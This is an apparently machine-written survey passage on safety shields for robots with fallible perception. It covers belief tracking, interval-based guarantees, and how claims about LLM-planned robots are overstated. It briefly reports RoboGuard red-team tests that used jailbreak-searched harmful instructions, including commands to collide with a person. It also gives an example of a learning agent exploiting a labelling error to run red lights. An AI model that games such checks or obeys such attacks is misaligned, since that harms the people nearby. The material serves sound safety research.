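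The program also treats its basic facts as independent unless a rule connects them. If designers enter the outputs of two person detectors as separate facts, and both detectors tend to miss kneeling cooks, the program will underestimate the chance that both are wrong.

The main advantage of Yang and colleagues' method is in training. A learner behind an ordinary shield updates its policy as if it had chosen the permitted actions itself, and can end up with a poor one. The ProbLog program is differentiable, so the learner can adjust its policy through the shield, with a penalty for low P(safe). Yang and colleagues report safer and more rewarding policies than with other shielding techniques. They prove that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in all states, but a robot with a fallible detector doesn't meet that condition.

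### A belief over the rule's automaton

For Rule 2 (no entering the handover area with a knife), the shield needs a probability for each state of the rule's automaton. Li and colleagues studied this problem for reward machines and proved that a task with a reward machine and hidden labels is equivalent to a POMDP, the model with hidden states and noisy observations that also underlies belief supports. Each state of this POMDP is a pair (s, u), where s is the world's state and u is the automaton's state. The world's state changes as before, the automaton's state changes according to the true label, and the agent sees only what it saw before. Every policy for one problem has a counterpart for the other that behaves identically and earns the same expected reward.

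The detector can't change which behaviour is best, because its outputs are calculated from observations the agent already has. A good detector only makes that behaviour easier to learn. But if part of the world is hidden, seeing the true labels can make a better behaviour possible.

Li and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the automaton's state:

- The naive method takes the detector's most likely label as true, like the shield that lost track of the knife.
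- Independent updating keeps a belief b over the automaton's states. If the detector gives each possible label σ the probability M(σ), the new belief in state u is the sum of b(u′) × M(σ) over all pairs of an old state u′ and a label σ that lead to u.
- Direct prediction, which Li and colleagues call temporal dependency modelling, trains a network on whole histories for which the true automaton state is known. The network then outputs a belief for any new history.

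#### Why repeated reports are not independent evidence

Independent updating treats the detector's error at each step as independent of its earlier errors. In the mining example of Li and colleagues, the robot gives one cell a 0.3 probability of holding gold. After it digs there once, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. Independent updating raises this to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after a second dig in the same cell and to 0.97 after ten. The correct belief is still 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell holds gold.

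The same error is dangerous for Rule 2. Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a knife, and in every frame its detector assigns a probability of 1 per cent to *put*, meaning that the gripper has just released the knife. Independent updating lowers the belief in the "carrying" state by 1 per cent each time. After 69 frames, or about seven seconds, the belief has fallen to about half, although the robot is still holding the knife.

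Independent updating also can't use later evidence to correct earlier labels. Li and colleagues prove this with an example in which a proposition is either always true or always false, with equal probability. The first observation is uninformative, so half of the belief moves to the automaton state for "it has been true". The second observation shows that the proposition was false all along, but the automaton has no transition back, so the method can't lower that belief whatever the detector reports.

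In the kitchen example, suppose the detector gives *pick* a probability of only 2 per cent as the gripper closes on a badly lit knife. Two seconds later the blade is in plain view. But *pick* refers to the moment of gripping, so its probability is now zero, and the belief in "carrying" stays at 2 per cent. A shield that tracks the object in the gripper together with the automaton state avoids this problem, because the clear view raises the probability that the object was a knife from the start.

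#### What the agents did

Li and colleagues tested the methods in four environments: the mining task, two grid worlds with camera images, and a simulated robot car. Except in the mining task, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour. In all four, direct prediction performed almost as well as an agent with access to the true labels. An agent with a general-purpose memory and no automaton made little progress in any of them. The results of the other two methods varied with the environment.

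| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | digs in the same cells again and again | digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through the junction, even at red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Household chores | enters the kitchen and cleans | stays outside | enters the kitchen and cleans |

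In the traffic world, an agent that reverses through the junction can't see the light. The chance that the light is red is usually below 50 per cent, so the naive method records no violation, and the agent learns to cross without looking. A policy can therefore exploit a labelling error that would seem harmless in a test on random behaviour.

In the chores world, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent can check only from inside the kitchen. Independent updating applies this chance again at every step, so after ten steps outside, the agent believes each chore is 98 per cent likely to be done and sees no reason to go in. The naive agent wrongly assumes that no chore is done, but this leads it to do the right thing and go in to look.

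In the robot-car task, the agent had to touch a pillar of a given colour. All three methods produced good policies, although only direct prediction gave accurate beliefs on recorded test runs. The other two gave uncertain beliefs mainly when the car was near the distance at which a touch counts, and the trained agents avoided this uncertainty by driving closer. A kitchen robot could similarly turn its camera towards the gripper before entering the handover area.

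Direct prediction needs training examples labeled with the true automaton state for one rule. Li and colleagues note that some transitions may be too rare to learn. They prove that direct prediction can represent the correct belief, which the other two methods sometimes cannot, but they don't prove that a trained network will learn it. None of their results bounds the probability of breaking a rule.

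#### Where the label probabilities come from

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also uses independent updating, and it derives the probability of each label from the sensor's error rates. In its office example, two of 108 cells have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor detects a machine with probability 0.99 when there is one and gives a false alarm with probability 0.01 when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, a detection is correct with probability

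(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65.

An accurate sensor can therefore give a doubtful label if the thing it detects is rare. The probability that a label is correct also depends on what the robot does. A robot that has learned to fetch coffee might be at a machine in one step out of ten, and a detection would then be correct with probability 0.92, although the sensor's error rates have not changed. This is a reason to store the error rates for each true state and let a model of the robot's movements supply the rest, as the interval shield below does.

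The paper also learns the automaton itself from noisy labels. It samples several possible label sequences for each recorded run, drawing each proposition with its estimated probability, and searches for a small automaton that agrees with most of them. It replaces the automaton when the belief at the end of an episode disagrees too often with the actual outcome. This requires the agent to know for certain how each episode ended. A shield in a kitchen usually has no such check, since nobody tells the robot when it has carried a knife past someone.

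### Intervals instead of one confusion matrix

The accuracy of a belief depends on the error rates used to compute it, which are estimated from a finite number of test images. Scarbro and Mangal therefore replace each entry of the confusion matrix with an interval. They assume that there are finitely many states, actions and reports, and that the designers know exactly how actions change the state. The result is an interval POMDP, in which the probability of each report in each state can take any value in its interval.

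The limits come from the method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose that n test images show state s and the detector gives report o on k of them. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more such reports would have probability α/2, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have probability α/2. If the images are independent, the interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α for any sample size. Wilson intervals, a common alternative, are narrower but can miss the true rate with probability greater than α, especially when that rate is close to 0 or 1.

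If a detector misses 10 of 500 people, the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate runs from about 1 to 4 per cent. If it misses none of n people, the interval runs from zero to 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is about 3.7/n at 95 per cent. The interval shield therefore never rules out an error just because none occurred in the test.

The guarantee requires all the intervals to be right at once. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. If that sum is α, the whole matrix lies within its intervals with probability at least λ = 1 − α. (This λ is a confidence level, not the limit on risk in the conformal shield.) The TaxiNet model in this paper has 16 states and 16 reports, so the matrix has 256 entries. For a λ of 95 per cent, each interval's error probability can be only about 0.0002, which raises the upper limit for an error that never occurred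 from 3.7/n to 9.2/n.

The experiments use intervals with a significance level of 0.05. If 0.05 is the error probability of each interval, the sum over 256 entries is far above 1, and λ is not positive. In that case, the intervals can still be useful, but they don't support the theorem's claim about confidence.

### From an interval matrix to a set of beliefs

If the error rates were known exactly, the shield would update its belief in the usual way. It would work out where the last action may have taken the system, multiply the probability of each state by the probability of the new report in that state, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the error rates are known only as intervals, each choice of rates within them gives a different belief, so the shield has to keep a set of beliefs.

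Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that never change. In the kitchen, these could be "the gripper holds a spatula" and "the gripper holds a knife". At the start, the probability of a spatula is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector's error rates lie in these intervals:

| True object | Reported "spatula" | Reported "knife" |
|---|---|---|
| spatula | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
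| knife | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

Each row has to add up to 1, which narrows the first column to 0.7–0.9 for a spatula and 0.2–0.4 for a knife. Now the detector reports "spatula". If b is the old probability of a spatula, w₁ the probability of this report for a spatula and w₂ its probability for a knife, the new probability is

b′ = b w₁ / (b w₁ + (1 − b) w₂).

It is lowest when b and w₁ are as low as possible and w₂ is as high as possible:

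(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 7/13, or about 0.54.

In the opposite case it is 27/31, or about 0.87. Entering the handover area is safe only with a spatula. The shield uses the lowest value, so it allows this action if the required probability β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6. A shield that used the middle of every interval would get 0.73 and allow the action for both values of β.

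Each additional report of a spatula multiplies the odds that the object is a spatula by at least 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, so six in a row raise the probability from at least 0.4 to at least 0.95. A shield based on belief supports would still block the handover area.

But the calculation treats the six reports as independent, given the object. The model lets the error rates vary from step to step, so it covers some correlated errors, as long as every rate stays inside its interval. It doesn't cover a knife that looks like a spatula from every angle, because once the detector has misread this knife, it will do so again with probability 1, not 0.4. The six reports then give no more evidence than the first one, which guaranteed only 0.54. Li and colleagues found this error in independent updating, and intervals don't remove it unless the designers estimate them from repeated views of the same object.

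#### Keeping the calculation small

The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store. Rescaling can make its edges curved, and the number of corner points grows exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal instead keep an envelope, a simpler set that contains all the possible beliefs. Their implementation uses a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state.

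The shield updates a limit by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. The update is not linear, because it contains products of two unknowns and a division. One known technique replaces each product with linear inequalities that every true value satisfies, and another removes the division by rescaling the variables. Neither step can shrink the envelope, so it still contains every possible belief.

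For each action, the interval shield then finds the lowest probability, across all beliefs in the envelope, that a perfect-perception shield, which knows the true state, would allow the action. The interval shield allows the action if this probability is at least β.

The envelope makes the shield more cautious than necessary. On TaxiNet, the probability the envelope assigned to an action was on average about 0.05 below the lowest value that Scarbro and Mangal found by sampling possible beliefs. If β is 0.95, that gap is as large as the whole margin for error. Updating the envelope took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 9 microseconds for a single belief. A kitchen detector running at ten frames per second would leave just enough time for the update, but only with a model as small as TaxiNet's.

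### The guarantee for a whole run

The perfect-perception shield starts from a set C of safe states and allows an action only if the next state is in C with probability at least γ. Scarbro and Mangal prove a guarantee for a single decision. If the detector's true error rates lie in their intervals, then, given everything the robot has observed, the perfect-perception shield would permit an action their shield allows with probability at least β.

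Their second theorem extends this to H steps. If the run starts in C and every action comes from the interval shield, then with probability at least λ over the test data, the shield keeps the system in C for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)^H.

The theorem contains two probabilities because the designers may have collected unrepresentative test images, and the robot may be unlucky during a run even if the images are good. The first happens with probability at most 1 − λ. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20 steps, the bound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires a β of 0.9995.

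The theorem assumes that the shield always allows at least one action. If the shield blocks every action, the guarantee does not cover what the robot does next.

#### A gap in the proof

The proof in the appendix multiplies the probabilities of remaining in C from one step to the next. By the chain rule, each factor has to be the probability of staying in C given that the run has been safe so far. The proof instead uses the first theorem's bound on the probability that the action is permitted given the history of actions and reports, which includes cases where the system has already left C unnoticed.

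The difference can matter in a world with two safe places, A and B, and one unsafe place, U. The action "go" takes the robot from A to B, from B to U and from U back to A, while "stay" leaves it where it is. With γ = 1, the perfect-perception shield permits "go" in A and U, where it leads to a safe place, and forbids it in B. The robot starts in A or B with equal probability, and its detector gives no information.

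At the first step, "go" is permitted with probability one half because the robot may be in A. The robot is then in B or U, and "go" is again permitted with probability one half, now because the robot may be in U. If β is 0.5, the interval shield allows "go" both times. By the formula, at least a quarter of runs should stay safe for two steps, but every run passes through U.

The bound holds if a run that leaves C can never return to it. The perfect-perception shield then permits no action outside C, so only runs that have been safe so far contribute to β, and conditioning on "safe so far" can only raise the probability. In TaxiNet's model, a run cannot leave the failure state, so the bound holds if runs can leave C only by entering that state. In other systems, designers can add a flag to the state to record whether the run has ever left C, and forbid every action once the flag is set.

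A weaker bound needs no such condition. The probability of leaving C within H steps is at most H(1 − β) + H(1 − γ), because each step adds at most 1 − β for a forbidden action and 1 − γ for leaving C by chance after a permitted one. With γ = 1 and 20 steps, this bound is 100 per cent for β = 0.95, so it guarantees nothing. For β = 0.999, both formulas give a safety probability of about 98 per cent. The doubtful step therefore improves the guarantee very little when the guarantee is strong enough to use.

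The sum also suggests a better way to allocate risk. The shield calculates a lower limit p on the probability that an action is permitted, which is often much higher than β. In the kitchen, braking has a p of 1 under Rule 1, and under Rule 2 only actions that lead into the handover area have a p below 1. A designer could have the shield add up 1 − p over the run and refuse any action that would take the total above 1 per cent. With γ = 1 and error rates inside their intervals, the run then leaves C with probability at most 1 per cent, however long it lasts. However, the total eventually reaches its limit, after which the robot can take only actions with p = 1.

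### How the shields compare in simulation

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on four simulated systems.

| System | States | Reports | Steps per run | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 20 | leaving the taxiway or turning too far |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 25 | hitting an obstacle on a grid |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 15 | letting a balanced pole tip or its cart go too far |
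| Refuel | 344 | 29 | 30 | a collision, or running out of fuel |

The error rates for TaxiNet come from the image data of Păsăreanu and colleagues, and those for CartPole come from a network that Scarbro and Mangal trained. They made up the error rates for the two grid worlds. For each system they trained a policy with the same noisy reports. If the shield blocked the policy's action, the robot took a random allowed action. Each run ended in failure, in success, or with the robot stuck.

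They compared the interval shield with four others. One acts on the latest report alone and has no memory. One keeps a single belief, calculated from average error rates. One approximates the set of beliefs by sampling 500 of them, which is faster than the envelope but may miss the worst case, so it has no guarantee. The last is the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues. For each shield with a threshold, they tried nine values of β from 0.5 to 0.95, with 200 runs each. These are the results for the value with the fewest failures, in per cent of runs:

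| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | stuck | safe | Obstacle: failed | stuck | safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval beliefs | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 | 5.5 | 80.5 | 14 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 | 26.5 | 47 | 8.5 | 86 | 5.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49 | 16 | 52.5 | 31.5 |
| Latest report only | 8.5 | 91.5 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Belief support | 9 | 91 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |

In these tests, the program drew the detector's error rates at random from the intervals at the start of each run. Scarbro and Mangal also searched the intervals for the fixed error rates that caused the most failures. With the rates they found, the interval shield failed in 27 per cent of TaxiNet runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5 per cent. On Obstacle, the figures were 7.5 and 12 per cent. Where they could run the interval shield, they searched for the rates that were worst for it and used the same rates for the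 other shields, so this test was hardest on their own method.

The support-based shield has no winning support on TaxiNet because the detector confuses so many positions that every support the robot can reach contains states with conflicting requirements. Winning supports exist on Obstacle, but the shield still blocked nearly every run because there are only three possible reports for 50 states. The shield without memory had the same problem, while shields that kept a belief could use earlier reports to tell states apart.

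The interval shield's lead over a single belief on TaxiNet is less certain than it appears from the table. Its failure rate was 25.5 per cent at β = 0.9 but 34 per cent at the stricter β = 0.95, about the same as the single-belief shield at that threshold. A stricter threshold should not cause more failures, so part of the difference is probably chance, and picking the best of nine thresholds after the runs favours lucky results. In an additional TaxiNet test with β = 0.9 and several interval widths, the lowest failure rates under the worst-case errors were 27 per cent for the interval shield and 29.5 per cent for the single-belief shield. The interval shield got stuck in 19.5 per cent of those runs, and the single-belief shield in 0.5 per cent.

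The single-belief shield completes more runs than the interval shield. With β = 0.9, it completed 63 per cent of TaxiNet runs and 42 per cent of Obstacle runs, while the interval shield completed at most 53 and 31 per cent. Which shield is preferable depends on how much harm a stuck system causes, since a stopped kitchen arm is a nuisance but an aircraft stopped on a taxiway may block another.

The envelope took too long to compute on CartPole and Refuel. On CartPole, where each report almost identifies the state, every shield that Scarbro and Mangal could run succeeded in 97 to 99.5 per cent of runs at its best threshold and never got stuck. On Refuel, where the reports do not show whether the robot has crashed or still has fuel, the single-belief shield avoided all failures only by getting stuck in 84 per cent of runs. The shield without memory, with β = 0.5, completed 97 per cent of runs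 and failed in the other 3 per cent.

All measured results were better than the theorem's bound. On TaxiNet with β = 0.95, the bound is 36 per cent, and 66 per cent of runs did not fail. On Obstacle, the bound is 28 per cent, and 94 per cent of runs did not fail. But runs that got stuck also count as not failing, and on Obstacle they made up most of the runs without a failure.

#### Comparison with the conformal shield

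Scarbro and Mangal also compared these shields with the earlier conformal shield, which allows an action only if it is safe in every state of a predicted set. They kept the TaxiNet dynamics and policy but used the detector from the conformal experiment, which worked with simulated images. These are the results for the fewest failures, again in per cent of runs and with randomly drawn error rates:

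| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5 per cent coverage | 12.5 | 85.5 | 2 |
| Interval beliefs, β = 0.9 | 32 | 46 | 22 |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47 | 15 | 38 |

With 95 per cent coverage, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75 per cent of runs. It has no memory, so it can't use earlier reports to narrow its set of possible states, and it ignores how likely each state in the set is. The single-belief shield completed more runs than the conformal shield at either setting. But the conformal shield had the fewest failures at its other setting, so a designer who has a safe way to stop might still choose it. The experiment kept the detector's behaviour fixed, so it did not test what happens when the shield changes the images the robot sees. This is the main open problem for the conformal guarantee.

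The paper reports 200 runs for each entry in this comparison, but the confidence intervals for the belief-based shields match 100 runs, which leaves their failure rates uncertain by about 10 percentage points in each direction.

### Which changes after testing the guarantee covers

The conditions a robot meets in use will never exactly match those of its tests. Scarbro and Mangal describe two ways they can differ. In control-based shift, the robot visits some states more or less often than it did in testing. In deployment shift, the detector's error rates within a state change.

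The interval shield is designed to handle control-based shift. Its error rates, like separate conformal thresholds for each state, stay valid if a new policy, or the shield itself, brings the arm close to people more often than during testing. The shield uses its own model of the robot's movements to calculate how likely each state is.

This works only if the mix of images within each state stays the same. If cooks lean over the gripper more often once the arm starts to stop for them, the change in policy has caused a deployment shift, and the average miss rate for a person within reach changes.

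The guarantee covers deployment shift only if the new error rates are still inside the intervals. The width of an interval depends on the number of test images, not on how much the kitchen may change. With ten times as many images, the intervals are about a third as wide, so the shield tolerates a smaller change. In the bright TaxiNet tests, the network's results for a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead give an interval of about 94 to 97 per cent for the probability of a correct report. In the dark, the rate was 45 per cent, about 50 percentage points below that interval.

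Designers can widen the intervals by testing in every condition they expect and taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. For the two TaxiNet conditions, the interval would run from about 42 to 97 per cent. The shield would then be valid in both, even if the light changed during a run, but each report would reduce its uncertainty much less and it would get stuck more often. The guarantee would still not cover untested conditions.

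The theorem also assumes that the model of the robot's movements is exact. If a heavy pan makes the kitchen arm brake more slowly than the model predicts, the belief and the list of permitted actions are wrong, and the intervals on the detector's error rates don't account for that. Scarbro and Mangal round the continuous positions and speeds in TaxiNet and CartPole to a small number of states, and the guarantee holds for the rounded model. They note that known bounds on rounding errors could be added to the proof, for example by lowering γ, but leave this to future work.

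## How are these guarantees misreported?

A guarantee for a shield with a fallible detector consists of conditions and a conclusion that follows if they hold. Anyone who repeats only the conclusion claims more than the proof supports. In most of the cases below, the theorem or measurement is sound, but an abstract or press release leaves out its qualifications.

Several of the cases involve robots that take orders in plain language. A large language model turns an instruction such as "deliver the book to the bookshelf" into a list of actions, and a separate program checks the list against formal rules. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) translate English safety rules into LTL, ask an expert to check the formulas, and block any planned action that would break one. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) check the plan while the model writes it, by setting the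 probability of any action that the rule's automaton rejects to zero. In RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, a second language model writes the formulas from the robot's map and a few general rules, such as not to harm anyone. The second model never sees the user's request, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly.

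These systems follow a rule's automaton and check what the robot plans to do, without considering what a person nearby might do in the meantime. Unlike the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, they aren't built by solving a game against the environment.

| Work | Claim | Where the assumption about labels stands | Source of the labels in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | behaviour meets the specification, in training and afterwards | the definition of the abstraction, which uses a function of the true state | the simulator |
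| Yang and colleagues (Safety Chip) | the system "strictly adheres" to its constraints | half a sentence in the method section | the simulator, or object states supplied to the software |
| Wu and colleagues (SELP) | plans follow the user's commands "with high confidence" | a labelling function with no error model | a simulator that runs the plans |
| Ravichandran and colleagues (RoboGuard) | the robot carries out unsafe plans in under 3 per cent of attacks, down from over 92 | the limitations section | simulated maps, and the robot's own map in physical tests |
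| Badithela and colleagues | a probability that a car meets its requirements | the abstract and the first page | a model with a known true class |
| Scarbro and colleagues | safety guarantees at run time despite perception errors | the method section and the discussion | test images with known positions |

Badithela and colleagues state most plainly the assumption that perception is correct. On their first page they write that the guarantee for a synthesized controller relies heavily on perfect input from perception, and that most real systems may not provide it. The other papers often leave the assumption unstated. According to *From Language to Logic* (2026), earlier temporal-logic methods typically define their propositions over structured states with fixed region labels and don't connect them to camera images. Such a model cannot represent a wrong label, so a paper can use it without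 stating that the labels are assumed to be correct.

### Proofs about plans and reports

When labels can be wrong, the safety theorem covers the reported trace, not the true one. SELP's proof covers even less, because its automaton reads action strings such as "Goto B_landmark" and moves to its next state without checking whether the drone arrived. The method therefore ensures only that the text of the plan satisfies the formula.

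Purdue University's *Purdue CS researchers earn Best Paper Finalist at 2025 IEEE ICRA* (2025) describes the same system to the public. In its example, an operator asks a drone to inspect a building without entering any dangerous zone. According to the article, SELP ensures that such rules are "strictly enforced with high confidence", which is a claim about where the drone flies. But the drone could follow a conforming plan into a hazard if its position estimate is off by a few metres or its map lacks one of the zones. The article suggests uses in eldercare and medical delivery and mentions neither kind of error.

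Sometimes the definitions already contain the substitution. *LogicGuard* (2025) presents a similar checker for agents that plan with language models. It models what the agent observes as a function of the true state, but defines unsafe states as a subset of the planner's abstract states. If the abstraction leaves out a person, a collision with that person might not count as unsafe, even though the paper gives collision avoidance as an example of a safety rule.

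Ravichandran and colleagues word their theorem more carefully. It guarantees a plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications", and they add that safety depends on whether the generated formulas match what the designer means by safe. In one of their tests, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no person at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraints and let the robot explore. After the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated and enforced a rule against approaching them.

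If the software had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no formula to violate, and the theorem would still have held. In the kitchen example the rule remains, but a missed person makes *near* false, so Rule 1 (whenever a person is within reach, the arm is still at the next step) does not require the arm to be still. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures.

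### Who counts the violations?

The Safety Chip experiments took place in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, with up to five constraints per task, such as closing the fridge after opening it. With expert-checked formulas, the safety rate was 100 per cent in both sets of experiments. The same planner scored 38 and 30 per cent without any constraints, and planners given the constraints as text in their instructions scored between 54 and 62 per cent.

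The shield took the truth value of every proposition from the simulator. A run counted as unsafe if it entered an invalid state of the automaton, and the shield was designed to block every action that led to one. A score of 100 per cent was therefore almost certain, and a lower score would have suggested a bug. The scores without a shield are informative because they show how often a language model breaks rules it has been given.

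In another row of the same table, the safety rate without the expert check was 84 per cent in one set of experiments and 94 per cent in the other. Some of the shield's formulas were mistranslations, and the violations must have been counted against the correct formulas, since a shield that works properly never violates its own. A test of perception likewise needs to let the shield act on labels that may be wrong and count violations using correct labels.

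Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Spot, a four-legged robot, with two tasks and up to ten constraints. The safety rate was again 100 per cent. But the software had access to the states of the objects, so no detector had to work out whether the coffee machine was on. The researchers also assumed no mechanical failures, because they wanted to measure planning under complex constraints. Supplying the labels makes sense for that purpose. In the abstract, however, they mention experiments in the simulator and on a real robot and conclude that the system "strictly adheres" to its constraints, which reads like a result about a robot that has to detect the states of objects itself.

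In RoboGuard's physical tests, the robot built its own map. Ravichandran and colleagues tried 35 harmful instructions, each disguised by a program that searches for wording that gets past a language model's refusals. The robot carried out all of them without RoboGuard and none with it. Zero out of 35 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 8 per cent. That limit assumes independent trials, but these were five rephrasings each of seven requests. The tests varied the wording of the attack and did not measure errors in the map. Ravichandran and colleagues also don't explain who or what decided whether an attack had succeeded.

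A shield's own log can miss breaches caused by wrong labels. In a constructed example, the kitchen robot picks up 500 knives, and the detector misreads 2 per cent of them. On average, ten carries go untracked and one of those ends in the handover area. The log shows no breach of Rule 2 (no entering the handover area with a knife), because the shield never recorded that knife. If the detector misread half of all knives, there would be about 25 breaches, and the log would still show none. An accurate count needs a source that the shield doesn't use, such as a person reviewing video or a metal detector under the counter.

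### Numbers that lose their units

A report can present a per-step probability as if it applied to a whole mission. Suppose a brochure calls the kitchen robot "99.8 per cent safe". That figure is correct for one pick-up, but the chance of a breach over 50 pick-ups is 9.5 per cent, as calculated earlier. To guard against this confusion, Scarbro and colleagues point out that the number of steps a shield looks ahead and the length of the run are different quantities, and that a longer lookahead doesn't improve their bound for the run.

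RoboGuard's rates could be misread in a similar way, though its developers don't make this mistake. The simulated robot carried out 2.3 per cent of the harmful requests that attackers had prepared without access to RoboGuard. This is a rate per attempt, so if attempts were independent, someone who made 30 of them would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Papers can misreport average coverage as coverage in each situation. Scarbro and colleagues write in their abstract that conformal prediction guarantees "for each observation" that the predicted set contains the actual state with a chosen probability. Their formula applies to a new image drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, so the guarantee is an average over images. The phrase is correct if it means that every new image has this chance before anyone has looked at it. But a kitchen robot designer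 may take it to cover every kind of image, including those with a person within reach. A detector can reach 95 per cent coverage even if its predicted sets miss the actual state in all of those images.

The same abstract presents local safety, meaning safety for each single decision, as a result of the shield, and the introduction describes this as a guarantee. The method section, however, leaves the proof to future work. Scarbro and colleagues are more careful about their theorem for whole runs. The abstract limits it to agents with perfect perception, and the evaluation begins with a reminder that it doesn't apply to the experiments.

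People can confuse confidence in the test data with the probability of a safe run. Suppose a manufacturer has 95 per cent confidence that its robot breaks Rule 2 on at most 1 per cent of days. An advertiser multiplies 0.95 by 0.99 and announces that the robot is safe with 94 per cent probability. For 1,000 robots with the same detector, this implies up to 60 breaches a day, but that fits neither of the two possibilities. If the test data were representative, there will be at most about ten breaches a day. If they were not, there could be far more every day, because all the robots share the same flaw.

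SELP's "high confidence" concerns the translation from English into a formula. The program uses a language model to write 20 paraphrases of the user's command, generates ten formulas from each, and keeps the largest group of logically equivalent ones. Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting gives high confidence if the model is right more than half the time. If each of the 200 formulas independently had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But all 200 come from the same command, so if the model consistently mistranslates it, most of them will contain the same mistake. In the same way, the detector that always misread one particular knife reported a spatula six times. Even full confidence in the formula is no evidence that the drone stays out of the hazardous zone, which is what Purdue's readers would take "high confidence"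 to mean.

### What happened to the stuck runs?

A shield that blocks every action never breaks a rule that only forbids things, so a safety rate means little without the share of runs in which the robot completed its task. Safety Chip (Yang et al.) and SELP (Wu et al.) both report a "safety rate" but define it differently. Safety Chip counts a run as safe if it never breaks a constraint, whether or not the robot completes the task. SELP also requires the robot to complete the task.

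In one experiment with formulas that nobody had checked, Safety Chip completed 76 per cent of the runs and kept the constraints in 84 per cent. Its rate by SELP's definition would be the share of runs that did both, which is between 60 and 76 per cent depending on the overlap. Yang and colleagues state that a safe run can be unsuccessful and print both rates, but readers can't see the difference when someone quotes only the safety rate.

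In three further tests, Yang and colleagues gave the robot constraints that contradicted its task, and Safety Chip correctly aborted without entering an unsafe state. Counting those runs as safe is reasonable, but stopping in the middle of a taxiway can be unsafe, so the reader needs to know how often the robot stopped and where.

Excluding stuck runs can change a result even more than counting them as safe. In the earlier comparison on the TaxiNet taxiing task, the conformal shield with 99.5 per cent coverage got stuck in 85.5 per cent of runs. Its failure rate is 12.5 per cent if those runs count as safe and 86 per cent if they are excluded.

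Scarbro and colleagues avoid both problems in their experiment by reporting the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and succeeding separately. They also explain that getting stuck lowers the other two probabilities, and that their baseline shield could never get stuck. Ravichandran and colleagues similarly tested whether RoboGuard blocks harmless requests by giving the physical robot ten harmless tasks, and it completed all of them. That is encouraging, but ten tasks are too few to rule out that RoboGuard blocks a quarter of harmless requests.

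### Estimates retold as guarantees

A model checker's result is exact only for the model it is given. In the car and taxiing examples, that model contains a confusion matrix estimated from test images. Suppose testers watch the kitchen robot pick up 100 knives and see no misreadings. They enter a misreading rate of zero in the matrix, the model checker returns a breach probability of zero for Rule 2, and the manufacturer advertises a "formally verified" robot. But 100 error-free trials are compatible with a misreading rate of up to 3 per cent. If the policy sends the robot to the handover area in one carry out of ten, a 3 per cent rate gives a breach probability of about 14 per cent over 50 pick-ups.

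Badithela and colleagues avoid this mistake. They call their result a probability of satisfaction, describe the confusion matrix as a statistical average in their abstract, and limit the analysis to static environments. Scarbro and colleagues put their model-checking results under the heading of empirical evaluation, separately from the theorem.

### In defence of conditional theorems

A theorem with an unrealistic condition is not necessarily a misreport. All proofs about physical systems have conditions, and formal methods at least force people to write them down. Tumova and colleagues say in their introduction that many assumptions of formal synthesis, such as perfect models of the robot and its environment, don't hold in practice. They describe the task as relaxing those assumptions while still offering meaningful guarantees. Research on shields has done this by starting from the 2017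 theorem, which assumed correct labels, and replacing that assumption with delayed labels, sets of possible states and intervals of error rates.

A conditional theorem also lets one team verify the shield while another tests the detector, and it identifies which detector errors matter. Yang and colleagues follow this division when they list truth values from neural networks as future work. They also write that meeting ISO 61508, an industrial safety standard they cite as a motivation, is beyond the scope of their paper. Because they state both limits, the full paper does not mislead readers.

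But conditions differ in whether a robot can meet them. "The brakes take at most two steps" may be true of a particular arm, and a test can support it. Practically no learned detector meets the condition in the Safety Chip paper, "perfect truth value functions", so a theorem with that condition, read literally, covers practically no robot that relies on such a detector. The theorem becomes useful for that robot once somebody works out how its conclusion weakens as the detector makes errors, as Badithela and colleagues did for the car. Until then, the abstract should at least mention the condition.

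An abstract has room to state its assumptions. "Given correct labels" takes only three words, and the conformal-shield abstract includes the phrase "perfect-perception agents". *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) shows that a modest claim needn't sound weak. Its rule-checking layer drops only the unsafe part of an instruction and carries out the rest. The conclusion explicitly makes no claim of protection against every conceivable attack and limits the result to a comparison with the baselines tested. However, those limits concern attacks and don't mention errors in perception.

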